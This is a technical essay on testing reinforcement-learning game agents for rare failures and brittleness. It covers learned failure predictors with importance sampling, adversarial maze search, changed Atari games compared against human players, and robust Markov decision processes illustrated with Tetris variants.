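Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tested two learned agents. One drives a car in the TORCS racing simulator and fails if it hits a wall. The other keeps a simulated humanoid standing and fails if the humanoid falls. The tester can choose the track or the humanoid's starting pose, but cannot control any other randomness.

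The tester wants to know f*(x), the probability that the agent fails from starting condition x. Learning this from the finished agent is impractical, because the median humanoid agent fails only once in 110,000 runs. Its training took fewer than 300,000 runs, so a predictor would need far more data than the agent did.

Versions of the agent from earlier in training fail much more often. Uesato and colleagues therefore recorded, for each training run, the starting condition, how far training had progressed, how much random noise was in the agent's moves and whether the agent failed. They dropped the earliest part of training, when failures were very frequent, and trained a network on the rest to predict failure, which required no new runs of the agent.

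To find a failure, the program draws 1,000 random tracks, or 10,000 random poses, and rates the risk of each with the predictor. The agent then runs only from the start with the highest predicted risk. If the agent survives, the program draws a new set and tries again.

The next table gives the expected number of runs needed to find one failure, as the median over five agents with the range in brackets.

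| Method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) |
| Repeating starts that caused failures in training | no failures found | 10,000 (9,000 to 220,000) |
| Learned failure predictor | 5 (3 to 11) | 33 (19 to 56) |

The predictor needed 198 times fewer runs for driving and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. These are medians of the five agents' separate ratios, so they differ slightly from the ratios of the medians in the table. In the median humanoid case, the expected search time fell from 77 hours to six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

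Retesting an agent from the starting conditions of earlier failures is much simpler and often helps, but the agent may have learned to handle those conditions while still failing on others. This happened with one humanoid agent, and the tester had to go back to random testing. The driving agents had trained on unusually sharp turns, so fewer than 20 of their recorded failures were on tracks that the ordinary generator could produce. The agents did not crash again on any of those tracks.

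The predictor helps because rating a start takes far less time than running the agent from it. It doesn't reduce the number of starts the program has to examine. Five driving runs involve rating 5,000 tracks, five times as many as random testing would use, and 33 humanoid runs involve rating 330,000 poses. In a game where generating a level takes longer than playing it, the method could be slower than random testing.

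Every start comes from the ordinary generator, so random testing would eventually find the same failures. That makes them more relevant to normal play than failures caused by an endless supply of S and Z pieces in Tetris. The humanoid failures are also fairly good evidence of brittleness, because Uesato and colleagues took the starting poses only from runs in which another trained agent had stayed upright. They had no such check for the tracks, although a sufficiently slow car could presumably get round most of them.

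### Estimating the failure rate without bias

A tester who deliberately picks dangerous starts will see far too many failures. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each failure a weight. Let P(x) be the probability of a start under the ordinary generator, Q(x) its probability in the test, and c_t equal 1 if run t fails and 0 otherwise. The estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_t)}{Q(x_t)}\, c_t$$

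If the test picks a start ten times more often than the game would, a failure there counts as a tenth of a failure. On average the two effects cancel exactly:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p] = \sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\, f_*(x) = \sum_x P(x)\, f_*(x) = p$$

The estimate is unbiased as long as the test has some chance of choosing every starting condition under which the agent can fail. Errors in the predicted risks make the estimate noisier but don't bias it.

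Uesato and colleagues show that the least noisy choice of Q is proportional to P(x)√f*(x). Because of the square root, a start from which the agent fails 1% of the time is sampled a tenth as often as one that is equally likely under P but always leads to failure. In practice, the program uses a learned predictor f in place of f*. It draws an ordinary start, accepts it with probability √f(x), and otherwise draws again.

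Suppose 1% of tracks are twisty, and the agent crashes on 16% of those but only 0.01% of the others.

| | Plain tracks | Twisty tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ordinary draws | 99% | 1% |
| Crash rate | 0.01% | 16% |
| Share of the test runs | 71% | 29% |
| Weight of one crash | 1.39 | 0.035 |

The true failure rate is 0.17%. Crashes occur about once in 590 runs in ordinary testing and about once in 22 in the weighted test, but both tests' estimates of the failure rate average 0.17%. The weighted test needs about a ninth as many runs to reach the same accuracy.

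Uesato and colleagues counted an estimate of the failure rate as good if it was within a factor of three of the true rate. To get a good estimate 95% of the time, random testing needed 11,000 driving runs and 510,000 humanoid runs, while the weighted test needed 750 and 15,000. They measured the true rates separately, with 5 million driving runs and 20 million humanoid runs.

The savings of about 14 and 34 times for estimating the failure rate are much smaller than those for finding a single failure. A search can stop at the first weakness it finds, but an accurate failure rate must account for all of them, including those the predictor rates as unlikely.

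Failure rates can also help choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent from different points in training. After 500,000 random test runs, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so random testing could not rank those 36. The weighted test picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would choose on average. Reliability did not rise steadily during training, so taking the last version would have been a poor choice.

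### When the predictor misleads

The method assumes that earlier agents fail in roughly the same situations as the final one, but not necessarily as often. The predictor still ranks the tracks correctly if the final agent fails on the same kinds of track a thousand times less often. But if early agents crash on sharp corners and the final agent crashes on long straights, the tester will try the wrong tracks.

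Importance sampling doesn't fully protect against a predictor that rates a dangerous start as almost safe. The test will rarely sample that start, so most estimates of the failure rate will be too low. When the test does sample it and the agent fails, the failure gets such a large weight that the estimate is far too high. The average over many repeated tests is still correct, but a tester who runs only one will probably believe the agent is safer than it is.

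Uesato and colleagues mention some protections. A predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates the risk, and their humanoid predictor also raises its estimate for poses unlike any in its records. A tester can also split the runs between random and weighted testing, and use the random result if random testing finds several failures. This takes at most twice as many runs as random testing alone.

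A bigger difficulty for Tetris and 2048 is that the method needs starting conditions that help predict failure. A game of Tetris always starts from the same empty board, and Trajectory PPO's average game lasts about 12,400 pieces, so almost everything that decides the result happens after the start. The tester could treat the whole piece sequence as the starting condition, but would then have to predict failure from thousands of pieces. Starting from boards saved in the middle of games and varying only the next few pieces would probably be easier.

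### Mazes that defeat strong navigators

If a game gives graded scores, a tester can skip the failure predictor and search directly for conditions that lower the score. Ruderman, Everett and colleagues did this in *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* with agents that navigate randomly generated 3D mazes from a first-person view. Such agents had reached human-level performance on average.

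*Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes the search as derivative-free optimisation that minimises the agent's expected reward. Derivative-free means the search uses only the scores from mazes it has tried, with no formula for how each wall affects the score. A simple version would change some walls, run the agent several times, and keep the change if the average score fell.

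The search found surprisingly simple mazes in which the agents failed to reach the goal at all. The probability of failure was low in most random mazes but close to 100% in a few of those the search found. Random sampling almost never produced mazes like these.

The mazes' difficulty probably doesn't fully explain the agents' failures. The human-level result is an average over ordinary mazes, so it doesn't show that people could solve these ones. But Kohli and colleagues report that the agents kept failing after many of the walls had been removed. Removing a wall can't make the shortest route to the goal longer, so the agents are unlikely to have failed on the original layouts merely because the route was too long. An open space might have fewer landmarks and be harder to explore, but it is hard to believe that no player could find the goal there.

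Ruderman and colleagues also found that the failures transferred between agents, including agents with very different network designs, so a quirk of one network can't fully explain them. The agents may share a gap in their training, since the ordinary generator almost never produces such mazes. Transfer alone would be weak evidence of brittleness, because an unsolvable maze would defeat every agent too, but the wall-removal result makes a shared gap more plausible.

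Testers must also guard against chance results. Suppose an agent fails 20% of the time on every maze, and a tester runs it three times on each of 1,000 mazes. The agent will fail all three runs on about eight mazes, even though all the mazes are equally hard. The tester should rerun the worst mazes with fresh randomness before reporting a failure rate for them.

### Bad worlds and bad players

Searching for the lowest score can find conditions in which any player would do badly. In *Optimising Worlds to Evaluate and Influence Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Everett, Cobb and colleagues (2019) trained a generative network to compress game worlds into short lists of numbers, then searched over those numbers for worlds where agents did worst or best. Searching the numbers is easier than changing a world pixel by pixel, and it tends to produce worlds that resemble those from the original generator.

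In Everett and colleagues' racing game, the agent earned a reward of 0.13 on the worst track and 0.99 on the best. The worst track had many sharp corners, and the agent consistently crashed on it, while the best was nearly rectangular. A careful driver could probably have done better on the worst track, which suggests the agent is brittle, but they give no best possible score for comparison.

In the other game, four agents compete to harvest resources, which grow back faster when there are more resources nearby. The search lowered the agents' average reward from 0.61 to 0.05 by spreading the resources out so that they grew back more slowly. It raised the reward to 0.92 by grouping the resources together and removing walls. Even a perfect player would harvest less from scattered resources, and without knowing how much less, we can't tell how much of the drop came from the agents' play.

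A search for brittleness should therefore look for a large gap between the agent's score and the best achievable score. A program can calculate the best score exactly in a small maze, but in a complicated 3D game the tester might have to use the score of a human or a stronger agent instead.

*Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) takes the exact approach, using a solver with access to each maze's full state to measure difficulty and give partial credit for incomplete solutions. The mazes contain mechanisms such as switches and gates, which the tester can vary one at a time while keeping the images, moves and scoring the same. Three vision-language models, which take images as well as text, solved only six of 150 episodes. They failed because the solutions were long, because they did not discover what the mechanisms do, and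 because each model had its own characteristic way of ending the game.

A tester doesn't need a clever search to find failures when the failure rate is 96%. The solver would be more useful with stronger agents, because testers could then search for mazes that are easy for the solver but that the agent fails. Ruderman and colleagues' results suggest that such mazes can exist even when an agent's average performance is high, but the 2026 experiment doesn't test whether current navigation agents still have this weakness.

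### Fuzz testing a Tetris agent

The 3/n bound and the importance-sampling formula apply to any agent. The 198-fold and 3,100-fold savings come from five agents on each of two control tasks. They are much less general, because they depend on how rarely those agents failed and how closely their failures resembled earlier ones. The maze result isn't entirely independent evidence, since four of its eight authors also worked on the driving and humanoid study.

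Fuzz testing is a related method from software engineering. A fuzzer makes small random changes to a set of inputs and keeps the changed inputs that cause a failure or unusual behaviour, to change again. For a game-playing policy, the inputs can be level layouts or sequences of chance events. Fuzzing needs no failure predictor, so it is useful for testing an agent whose training records are unavailable.

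Tetris would be a convenient game to try this on. A fuzzer could start with the S and Z sequence that ended trajectory PPO's game after roughly 100 pieces, change a few pieces, and keep the new sequence if the agent cleared fewer rows. Chen and colleagues' program could simulate a million 100-piece games, one per sequence, in about 42 minutes, not counting the time the agent needs to rank its placements.

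A beam search like those used for HATETRIS could then play each damaging sequence with access to all the pieces in advance. If it cleared 30 rows where the agent had cleared 10, the agent's regret would be at least 20 rows. Some of that gap might come from the search's access to future pieces, so a tester would also want to run other agents that see only the current piece.

A tester could not use the fuzzer's worst sequence to estimate how often the agent fails in ordinary play, since any particular sequence of 100 random pieces has a probability of 7⁻¹⁰⁰. To estimate that rate, the tester could save boards from ordinary games and vary only the next ten pieces. There are 282 million possible ten-piece sequences, few enough for a weighted test to try the dangerous ones more often and still try the rest.

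## Game suites with changed noise and changed rules

A tester can also add or remove randomness in a game, or change its rules, then rerun the same agent without an adversary. Every agent usually gets the same changes, so the scores are a poor measure of any one agent's worst case, but they can show which features of the training game an agent depended on.

### Unreliable actions and faulty predictions

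The General Video Game AI (GVGAI) competition tests programs on small arcade games they haven't seen. In its planning tracks, a program doesn't get the rules, but it can use a forward model, a copy of the game that simulates the result of a move. It has 40 milliseconds to choose each move.

*General Video Game AI* (Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues, 2018) surveys the competition and related research, including a robustness study of the 2014 and 2015 winners. The study introduced unreliable actions, a faulty forward model and score penalties. Simple sample agents rose in the rankings, while controllers based on best-first search or A* handled noise badly.

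Best-first search and A* look for a route to a goal by repeatedly extending the most promising path. If each action has a 10% chance of going wrong, a 20-move plan runs without error only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the time. The program can replan after a mistake, but some mistakes are fatal, and a search that treats its predictions as certain doesn't account for the risk of moving close to a pit. An agent that looks only one move ahead loses less performance because it doesn't rely on later moves.

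Unreliable actions make the game harder, so even a perfect player might score less. A faulty forward model leaves the game unchanged, and a player who knew the rules would score as before, so any drop in score comes from the program's dependence on the model's predictions. Score penalties change how many points are available, which makes scores with and without them hard to compare.

The sample agents may have risen in the rankings without scoring any better in the games. The competition awards 25 points for first place in a game, 18 for second, 15 for third and so on, so an agent moves up whenever stronger agents drop below it. Many of the games also have random items or enemies, which makes every evaluation noisy (*Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing*, 2025).

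Most of the winners were planners, not learned agents. OLETS, the 2014 winner, was a tree search, and the three 2015 winners combined several methods or switched between them. Their trouble with noise is evidence about search methods designed for predictable outcomes, and only indirectly about policies trained under one randomiser.

### Sticky actions and memorised games

In a game without randomness, an agent can score well by repeating one good sequence of button presses, much like the ones that set the HATETRIS records. An ordinary test would not show that the agent can't react to anything new.

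In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), Machado, Bellemare and colleagues added sticky actions to the Arcade Learning Environment, a widely used set of Atari 2600 games for testing agents. Sticky actions are a form of randomness in which the game ignores the agent's new choice and repeats its previous action, usually with probability 0.25. At that probability, a memorised sequence with 50 button changes would run without any delay only about once in 1.8 million tries (0.75⁵⁰ ≈ 5.7 × 10⁻⁷).

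Even a perfect player can also lose points when a button press comes late, especially in a fast game. If an agent trained without sticky actions scores less with them, part of the drop may come from the harder controls. Training a second agent with sticky actions would help separate the causes, because its score shows what a player can achieve despite the delays.

StarCraft researchers found a similar problem in a set of battles for teams of agents. The battles had so little randomness that policies could win some of them while ignoring most of their observations. A revised set, SMACv2, varies the battles to make such policies less useful.

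### Agents that depend on random moves

Removing randomness can also expose a weakness. Nodari (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on Keys World, a small grid of three rooms and a hallway. The agent must fetch two keys, one at a time, open two doors and reach a goal within 500 steps. A reward machine, a diagram of the task's stages, tracks the agent's progress.

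During training, the agents picked a random move 10% of the time to explore. Separately, any move had a 10% chance of a random outcome. Most of the agents learned to walk into a wall at one or more places in the hallway, where they stayed until a random move freed them. This habit was hard to notice in the training results because the agents eventually got away.

For testing, Nodari switched off the agents' own random choices. Average success was then only 30%, and the successful runs took about 100 steps. The game's own random outcomes apparently remained, so the agents had lost only about half of the randomness that had helped them get unstuck. Randomness of either kind affected 19% of moves in training, against 10% in the test, so an escape that needed three such moves in a row would still have become about seven times rarer.

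The test changed nothing in the game, so the low success rate is due to the policies the agents had learned. One of the ten agents had learned a sound policy and succeeded every time, in 65 steps on average. All ten agents in another group, which had received extra rewards during training for progress through the task, also succeeded every time.

Agents can also perform better when chance is less harsh. The Tetris agents scored far higher under the seven-bag randomiser. Bad luck did not help them, whereas the Keys World agents needed random moves to correct a mistake in their policy.

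### The same rules on a new level

The GVGAI competition also had a learning track, in which agents trained without a forward model. In 2018, entrants received two levels of each game for training, and the organisers kept three others secret. They also ran several sample agents, including a deep Q-network (DQN), which does Q-learning with a neural network. These are the average scores on the secret levels of one game.

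| Player | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 61.5 | −1 | 0.3 |
| OLETS, with a forward model | 41.7 | 48.6 | 3.1 |
| Random moves | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

DQN beat the planner on level 3, which closely resembled one of the training levels. On level 4, DQN did slightly worse than random moves, although the planner scored higher than it had on level 3. A player with a forward model could therefore have avoided at least 49 points of DQN's shortfall on level 4.

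Level 5 is much less informative. DQN's score is almost as low there, but the planner's score also fell, to 3.1. The level may be very hard, or it may suit the planner badly. Testing DQN alone would not have revealed this difference between the two levels.

### Why an easier game gives cleaner evidence

Let A be an agent's score in the original game and A′ its score in the changed one, and let B and B′ be the best possible scores in the same two games. The agent's brittleness is then

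$$(A - A') - (B - B')$$

If the changed game is harder, the best possible score falls by B − B′, and usually nobody knows how large that fall is. If the changed game is at least as easy, B′ is at least as large as B, so the brittleness is at least A − A′. The whole fall in the agent's score is then due to the agent, and the tester doesn't need to know the best score in either game.

This argument holds only if the change makes the game easier for the best player and points mean the same in both versions. Removing an enemy makes a game safer, but it may also remove points the player could have earned by hitting it. It helps to have scores in the changed game from people or from agents trained on it.

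### Frozen agents and retrained agents

In *HackAtari* (2024), Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues change Atari games by overwriting values in the console's memory during play. They can stop the cars in Freeway, for example, or hold the floating ice still in Frostbite. They trained agents with PPO on the original games, then tested them on the original and changed versions. They also trained new agents directly on the changed versions and asked at least three people to play.

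The scores below are averages. People practised only on the original games.

| Game and change | Original agent, original game | Original agent, changed game | Agent trained on changed game | People, original game | People, changed game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, all cars at the same speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| Frostbite, ice stays still | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 | 29,360 |
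| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 |
| Pong, opponent waits after each return | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Boxing, player has one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |

In Ms. Pac-Man, agents trained on the new maze scored almost as much as the original agents did on the old one, so the new maze is not much harder for this kind of agent. The original agents scored lower on the new maze almost entirely because they had trained on a single layout.

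A small drop in score can hide serious brittleness if the game has become much easier. The original Frostbite agents lost only 48 points on the still ice, but agents that had practiced on it scored 991 and people scored far more, so the original agents missed many points they could have earned.

In Boxing with one arm, the retrained agents scored 82.2, so a good result was possible. Comparing agents only with a few people would be risky because the people also did worse with one arm, which might suggest that the original agents' low scores were unavoidable.

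The Kangaroo results are harder to interpret. The player controls a mother kangaroo who earns points by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching her joey. Without the monkeys and coconuts, people reached the joey safely and scored far more than before, but both groups of agents scored zero. The original agents had never learned to reach the joey, and the new ones never discovered the reward for it in training. The change exposed a skill the agents had always lacked, and the scores don't show whether it also disrupted skills they had. Donkey Kong without barrels gave the same pattern.

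In Pong the cause is clearer. The computer opponent normally follows the ball, so an agent can judge the ball's height by watching the opponent's paddle. When the opponent stands still after returning the ball, that clue is gone, although the ball is as visible as before. Images showing which parts of the screen influenced the agent highlighted the ball and both paddles, so they didn't reveal the shortcut. Because the Pong test changes the opponent's behaviour, it is less direct evidence about chance events than the changes to cars, ice or mazes.

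All these results come from three training runs per game, with fairly short training of 10 million frames. The human averages are also rough, because some comparisons included only three people. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, the human average was 6,149 with a standard deviation of 5,097.

### A larger test with 128 people

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with more agents, longer training and more people. Their agents had trained for 200 million frames, usually with sticky actions, and played 30 games in each version. The tests also used sticky actions, so memorised button presses are unlikely to explain the results.

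To compare games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues subtract the score of random play, R, from each player's score, M, and measure the relative change:

$$\frac{(M_{\text{changed}} - R_{\text{changed}}) - (M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}})}{|M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}}|}$$

A result of −100% means the agent has fallen to the level of random play. In Asterix, replacing the main character with Obelix lowered the PPO agents' score from 8,588 to 5,594, a fall of 35%. But the score for random play rose from 219 to about 2,060, presumably because the objects were worth more. Subtracting the random-play score from the agents' score in each version gives a fall of 58%. This may still understate the decline, since a perfect player's score would probably have risen too.

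Each person practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and the changed version for another 15. Their scores rose on 13 of the 15 games, fell slightly on Bank Heist and fell more on Ms. Pac-Man. The agents' scores fell sharply on most of the changes. IMPALA, a method that trains on games from many copies of the agent at once, did best of the pixel-based methods, but its scores still fell by more than half on 10 of the 15.

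Freeway gives some of the clearest results. The player guides a chicken across a busy road and gets one point per crossing. Stopping the cars should make the game trivial. The table gives typical scores for three other training methods, C51, PPO and M-DQN.

| Player | Original game | All cars stopped | Cars stopped at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| C51 | 32 | 0 | 34 |
| PPO | 31 | 8 | 39 |
| M-DQN | 34 | 0.4 | 40 |
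| IMPALA | 33 | 35 | 11 |
| People | 18 | 36 | not tested |

The agents had nearly equal scores in the original game. With all the cars stopped, people and IMPALA made about 35 crossings, while the other three agents made eight or fewer. Perhaps those three had learned to wait for cars to pass, and so kept waiting. But when the cars stopped at the edge, the order reversed and IMPALA did worst, so its high score with all the cars stopped does not show that it is more robust in general.

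In Ms. Pac-Man, the new maze may not simplify the game. After subtracting the score from random play, people's scores fell by about 37% on the new maze, and the PPO agents' scores fell by about 98%. Blüml and colleagues suggest that people may have been tired, or may have learned a safe route that didn't exist in the new maze. The drop in people's scores leaves some doubt about how hard the new maze is, but difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the agents' much larger drop.

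### How far the human comparison goes

People always played the changed version last, so practice probably explains part of their improvement. In Breakout, where the test only changed colours, their average rose from 8.4 to 10.3. This increase is much smaller than the doubling in Freeway and may give a rough idea of the effect of practice, although the uncertainty ranges are wide.

People could also adapt during their 15 minutes with the changed game, whereas the agents' weights were frozen. In one example, the page that participants saw before playing told them that all the cars would be stopped. These advantages weaken the conclusion that people had learned the original game in a deeper way, but not the evidence that the agents are brittle, because the human scores still show what was possible. A useful comparison would be to let the agents train for another 15 minutes of play on the changed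 version.

Blüml and colleagues picked the 15 changes for the human study partly because most agents did badly on them. The results therefore prove that agents can fail when a game is made simpler, but exaggerate how often this happens. In the full set of 32 changes, the PPO agents' raw scores fell on 26 and rose on six, and some of the rises were small. Other agents gained a lot from particular changes. When the flying enemies in StarGunner stopped moving, IMPALA's score rose from about 167,000 to 878,000, but PPO's fell from about 29,000 to 4,200.

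Some of the failures come from vision. Recolouring the player and ball in Breakout cut the PPO agents' score from 391 to 4, even though the gameplay stayed the same. Agents given a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels were mostly unaffected by colour changes. They still did badly on many gameplay changes, so better vision would solve only part of the problem.

Even the full set contains only changes that somebody thought of. Fuzz testing could look for other failures by searching combinations of car speeds, maze layouts and starting positions. Testing the retrained agents or human players on the same combinations could then show which failures were avoidable.

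### Language models as players

Language models that also accept images can play games they weren't trained to play, so there may be no randomiser from training to compare with the one in the test. A tester can still run the same model under ordinary and changed chance events and measure the difference in performance. The model may also know the usual rules from its training text, and that knowledge could mislead it when a rule changes.

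*VideoGameBench* (2025) tested models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro on popular video games. In a small check of how much results vary, Gemini 2.5 Pro played five runs of Kirby, the only game in which it had reached a checkpoint. Scores in Civilization I were especially noisy because each game is random. The rules for chance stayed the same, so these repeated runs measure ordinary luck.

The models also made very little progress in the games. On a finer scale based on the furthest point reached, their overall scores ranged from about 0.5% to 1.1% of the way through. A harsh change could hardly lower such scores, so an unchanged score would not be evidence of robustness. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the test would be more informative now.

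*See, Symbolize, Act* (2026) includes tests with added noise on Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders. The Space Invaders results vary widely because the aliens stand so close together that random shots can still score points. Such a game is a poor test of brittleness, since a confused player may score almost as well as a competent one.

A better test would use a game that the model already plays well, such as 2048 on a small board. The tester could fix a few hundred sequences of random numbers in advance and use each one to generate tiles under both the ordinary rule and a harsher one, such as equal numbers of 2s and 4s. Exact solutions exist for boards this small, so the tester could subtract the drop in score that even a perfect player would have. Telling the model about the harsher rule in half of the games would show whether the rest of the drop came from a wrong assumption about the tiles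 or from poor play on the harder boards.

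## Training agents for harsh chance, and what it costs

A solver can calculate the best possible score on a tiny 2048 board, but not in full-sized Tetris. There, a tester can instead train a new agent under the harsh chance events and compare it with the old one. Let A be the old agent's score in the ordinary game, F its score when the events become harsh and its weights stay frozen, and T the new agent's score under the same harsh events. The old agent's fall splits into two parts:

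$$A - F = (T - F) + (A - T)$$

The new agent scored T, so that score was possible, and the old agent lost T − F points through its own play. The other A − T points may have been out of reach for any agent, or the new agent may have trained badly. In Delfosse and colleagues' changed Ms. Pac-Man maze, for example, T − F was 1,772 points and A − T was only 84. In Kangaroo, the retrained agents scored zero, so T gave almost no information about the best possible score.

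A retrained agent is also a fairer benchmark than an offline player, because it can't see the next piece either.

### Tetris with only S and Z pieces

*SZ-Tetris as a Benchmark for Studying Key Problems of Reinforcement Learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2010) proposed a game that suits this comparison. It uses the standard Tetris board, but every piece is an S or a Z, with equal probability. Games end after a few hundred rows at most, so training and testing take little computation.

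They also wrote a player by hand. It divides the board into five lanes, as Burgiel's proof does, and stands S pieces upright in the two left-hand lanes and Z pieces in the two on the right. The middle lane takes one type until the stack rises above 16 rows, then switches to the other. This player clears 182 rows on average, according to *High-Dimensional Function Approximation for Knowledge-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Jaśkowski, Szubert and colleagues, 2015), while the best agent that Szita and Szepesvári trained cleared 133.

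Jaśkowski and colleagues did better with n-tuple networks, the lookup tables that Guei used for 2048. Their largest network covered every four-by-four patch of the board and had about 4.5 million entries. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya then raised the record with a small neural network whose inputs were column heights, height differences and holes (*Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, 2017).

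| Player | Average over training runs | Best single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Szita and Szepesvári, written by hand | (no training) | 182 |
| Szita and Szepesvári, learned | not given | 133 |
| Jaśkowski and colleagues, 21 board features | 125 | 181 |
| Jaśkowski and colleagues, four-by-four patches | 218 | 295 |
| Elfwing and colleagues, neural network | 263 | 320 |

The best learned score rose from 133 to 320 rows in seven years, although the game had not changed. Anyone who had used the 2010 agent as T would have attributed at least 187 rows of difficulty to the game when they came from poor training. Small design choices also affect the score. Jaśkowski and colleagues applied the same learning rule to the 21 board features and to the patches. The agent using the features still scored close to zero after a million games, while the one using the patches averaged 218. Agents trained on the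 features by evolutionary search never passed 50 rows until they also had a simple rule against moves that lose immediately.

In these games, Elfwing and colleagues' agents averaged 263 rows with a standard deviation of only 80, whereas in ordinary Tetris the standard deviation roughly equals the mean. This narrower spread fits a board that gets steadily worse until it fails, so a good player slows the decline. Jaśkowski and colleagues saw their best agent do something of this kind. It sometimes buried a hole, which looked like a mistake but made older holes easier to reopen later.

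Scores from games with random S and Z pieces aren't directly comparable with scores from games with alternating ones. Burgiel's limit of 69,600 pieces applies to strict alternation, where the numbers of S and Z pieces never differ by more than one. With random draws, the standard deviation of the difference between the two counts after n pieces is √n. A game of 263 rows uses about 660 pieces, so a surplus of 26 of one type is normal, and 26 pieces fill 104 squares, more than half the board. Random draws also produce runs of one type, which are easy while they last, so it isn't obvious which version is harder.

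F is still unknown because none of these studies tested a frozen seven-piece agent on random S and Z pieces. Chen and colleagues' agents cleared 34 to 75 rows, but that result can't be used as F because the board was half as high and the sequence was fixed. With all seven pieces, the best average on the full board in Algorta and Şimşek's survey was about 51 million rows. T − F would look negligible next to a fall from 51 million to a few hundred, whatever F is, so the ratio F/T would be more informative. For example, a frozen agent that cleared 100 rows would reach less than a third of what a trained one can.

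### Retraining for every set of rules

In *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a new agent for each version of the game and used the agent's score to measure how hard that version is. The player picks one of h blocks on offer and places it on an eight-by-eight grid, where blocks do not fall and cannot be rotated. Full lines disappear and earn a point each, and a random block replaces the one the player used. The agent combines a neural network with a tree search that handles the player's move and the random block separately.

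| Blocks to choose from | Average score at the end of training | Training rounds until it steadily reached the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.0 | never |
| 2 | 4,126.1 | 160 |
| 3 | 6,544.0 | 61 |

The environment stopped every game at 6,750 points, so the true gap between two blocks and three may be much larger than the table shows.

The order of the rows is predictable without an experiment, because a player with three blocks can ignore one, so more choice can't lower the best possible score. The experiment measures the size of the effect, at least for this agent. The 39 points could be close to the best possible score with one block, or the training could have failed, as it did in Kangaroo.

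Wang and colleagues also changed the randomiser by adding blocks of five squares. Every addition lowered the score, and a T-shaped block lowered it most. Showing the player which blocks come next helped, but less than offering a wider choice did.

All of these scores are values of T, because each agent played only under rules it had trained on. If the three-block agent were moved to the one-block game and scored 20, its score would fall by more than 6,500 points, but only 19 of those points would be provably avoidable.

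### Robust Markov decision processes

An agent that retrains on one harsh randomiser prepares only for that one, whereas a robust Markov decision process lets it prepare for a whole set. A Markov decision process is the standard model of a game against chance, and consists of positions, moves, points, and the probability of each next position. In the robust version, the designer supplies a set of allowed probabilities, and the agent looks for the policy that scores best when the least favourable ones apply. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, trace the approach to Iyengar (2005) and to Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005).

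Let U(s′) be the set of allowed probabilities after the afterstate s′. The robust Bellman equation is then

$$V(s') = \min_{Q \in U(s')} \sum_e Q(e)\, \max_a \,[\, r(s'+e,a) + \gamma V(f(s'+e,a)) \,]$$

where γ is the discount on later points. The only change from the ordinary equation is the minimum at the front. Pan, Chen and Lin (2023), in *Adjustable Robust Reinforcement Learning for Online 3D Bin Packing*, define the set by its distance from the ordinary probabilities P:

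$$U(s') = \Big\{\, Q : \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_e |Q(e) - P(e \mid s')| \le \rho \,\Big\}$$

This allows the adversary to move a total probability of ρ from good events to bad ones.

One update of this equation, called a backup, is easy to do by hand. Take the earlier choice in Tetris between leaving a well (28 rows if the next piece is an I, 7 otherwise) and staying flat (9 rows). The worst allowed randomiser takes ρ away from the I's usual 1/7 and gives it to other pieces, so for ρ up to 1/7 the well is worth

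$$\left(\tfrac{1}{7} - \rho\right) \times 28 + \left(\tfrac{6}{7} + \rho\right) \times 7 = 10 - 21\rho$$

| ρ | Value of the well | Value of staying flat | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | Leave the well |
| 0.02 | 9.58 | 9 | Leave the well |
| 0.05 | 8.95 | 9 | Stay flat |
| 1/7 or more | 7 | 9 | Stay flat |

The choice changes at ρ = 1/21, or about 4.8%. With ρ at zero the agent plays expectimax, and with a large enough ρ it plays minimax. Under the ordinary randomiser, staying flat does one row worse on average. In the worst allowed case, it does better by only 0.05 rows at ρ = 0.05 and by two rows at ρ = 1/7.

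The equation gives the adversary a fresh ρ on every turn. At ρ = 0.05, the adversary can hold the chance of an I piece at 9.3% for the whole game, which raises the chance of 13 pieces without one from 13% to 28%. This assumption is too pessimistic for a player who expects one short stretch of bad luck.

A bigger problem is that raising ρ can't prepare an agent for alternating S and Z pieces without preparing it for every possible sequence. A randomiser that deals only those two pieces, with equal probability, is at a distance of 5/7 from the ordinary one. Strict alternation makes each piece certain, which raises the distance to 6/7. A set with ρ = 6/7 lets the adversary make any piece certain, so it is the same as full minimax. A set that allows only ordinary draws and extra S and Z pieces would be less pessimistic, but its designer would have to know beforehand which pieces to worry about.

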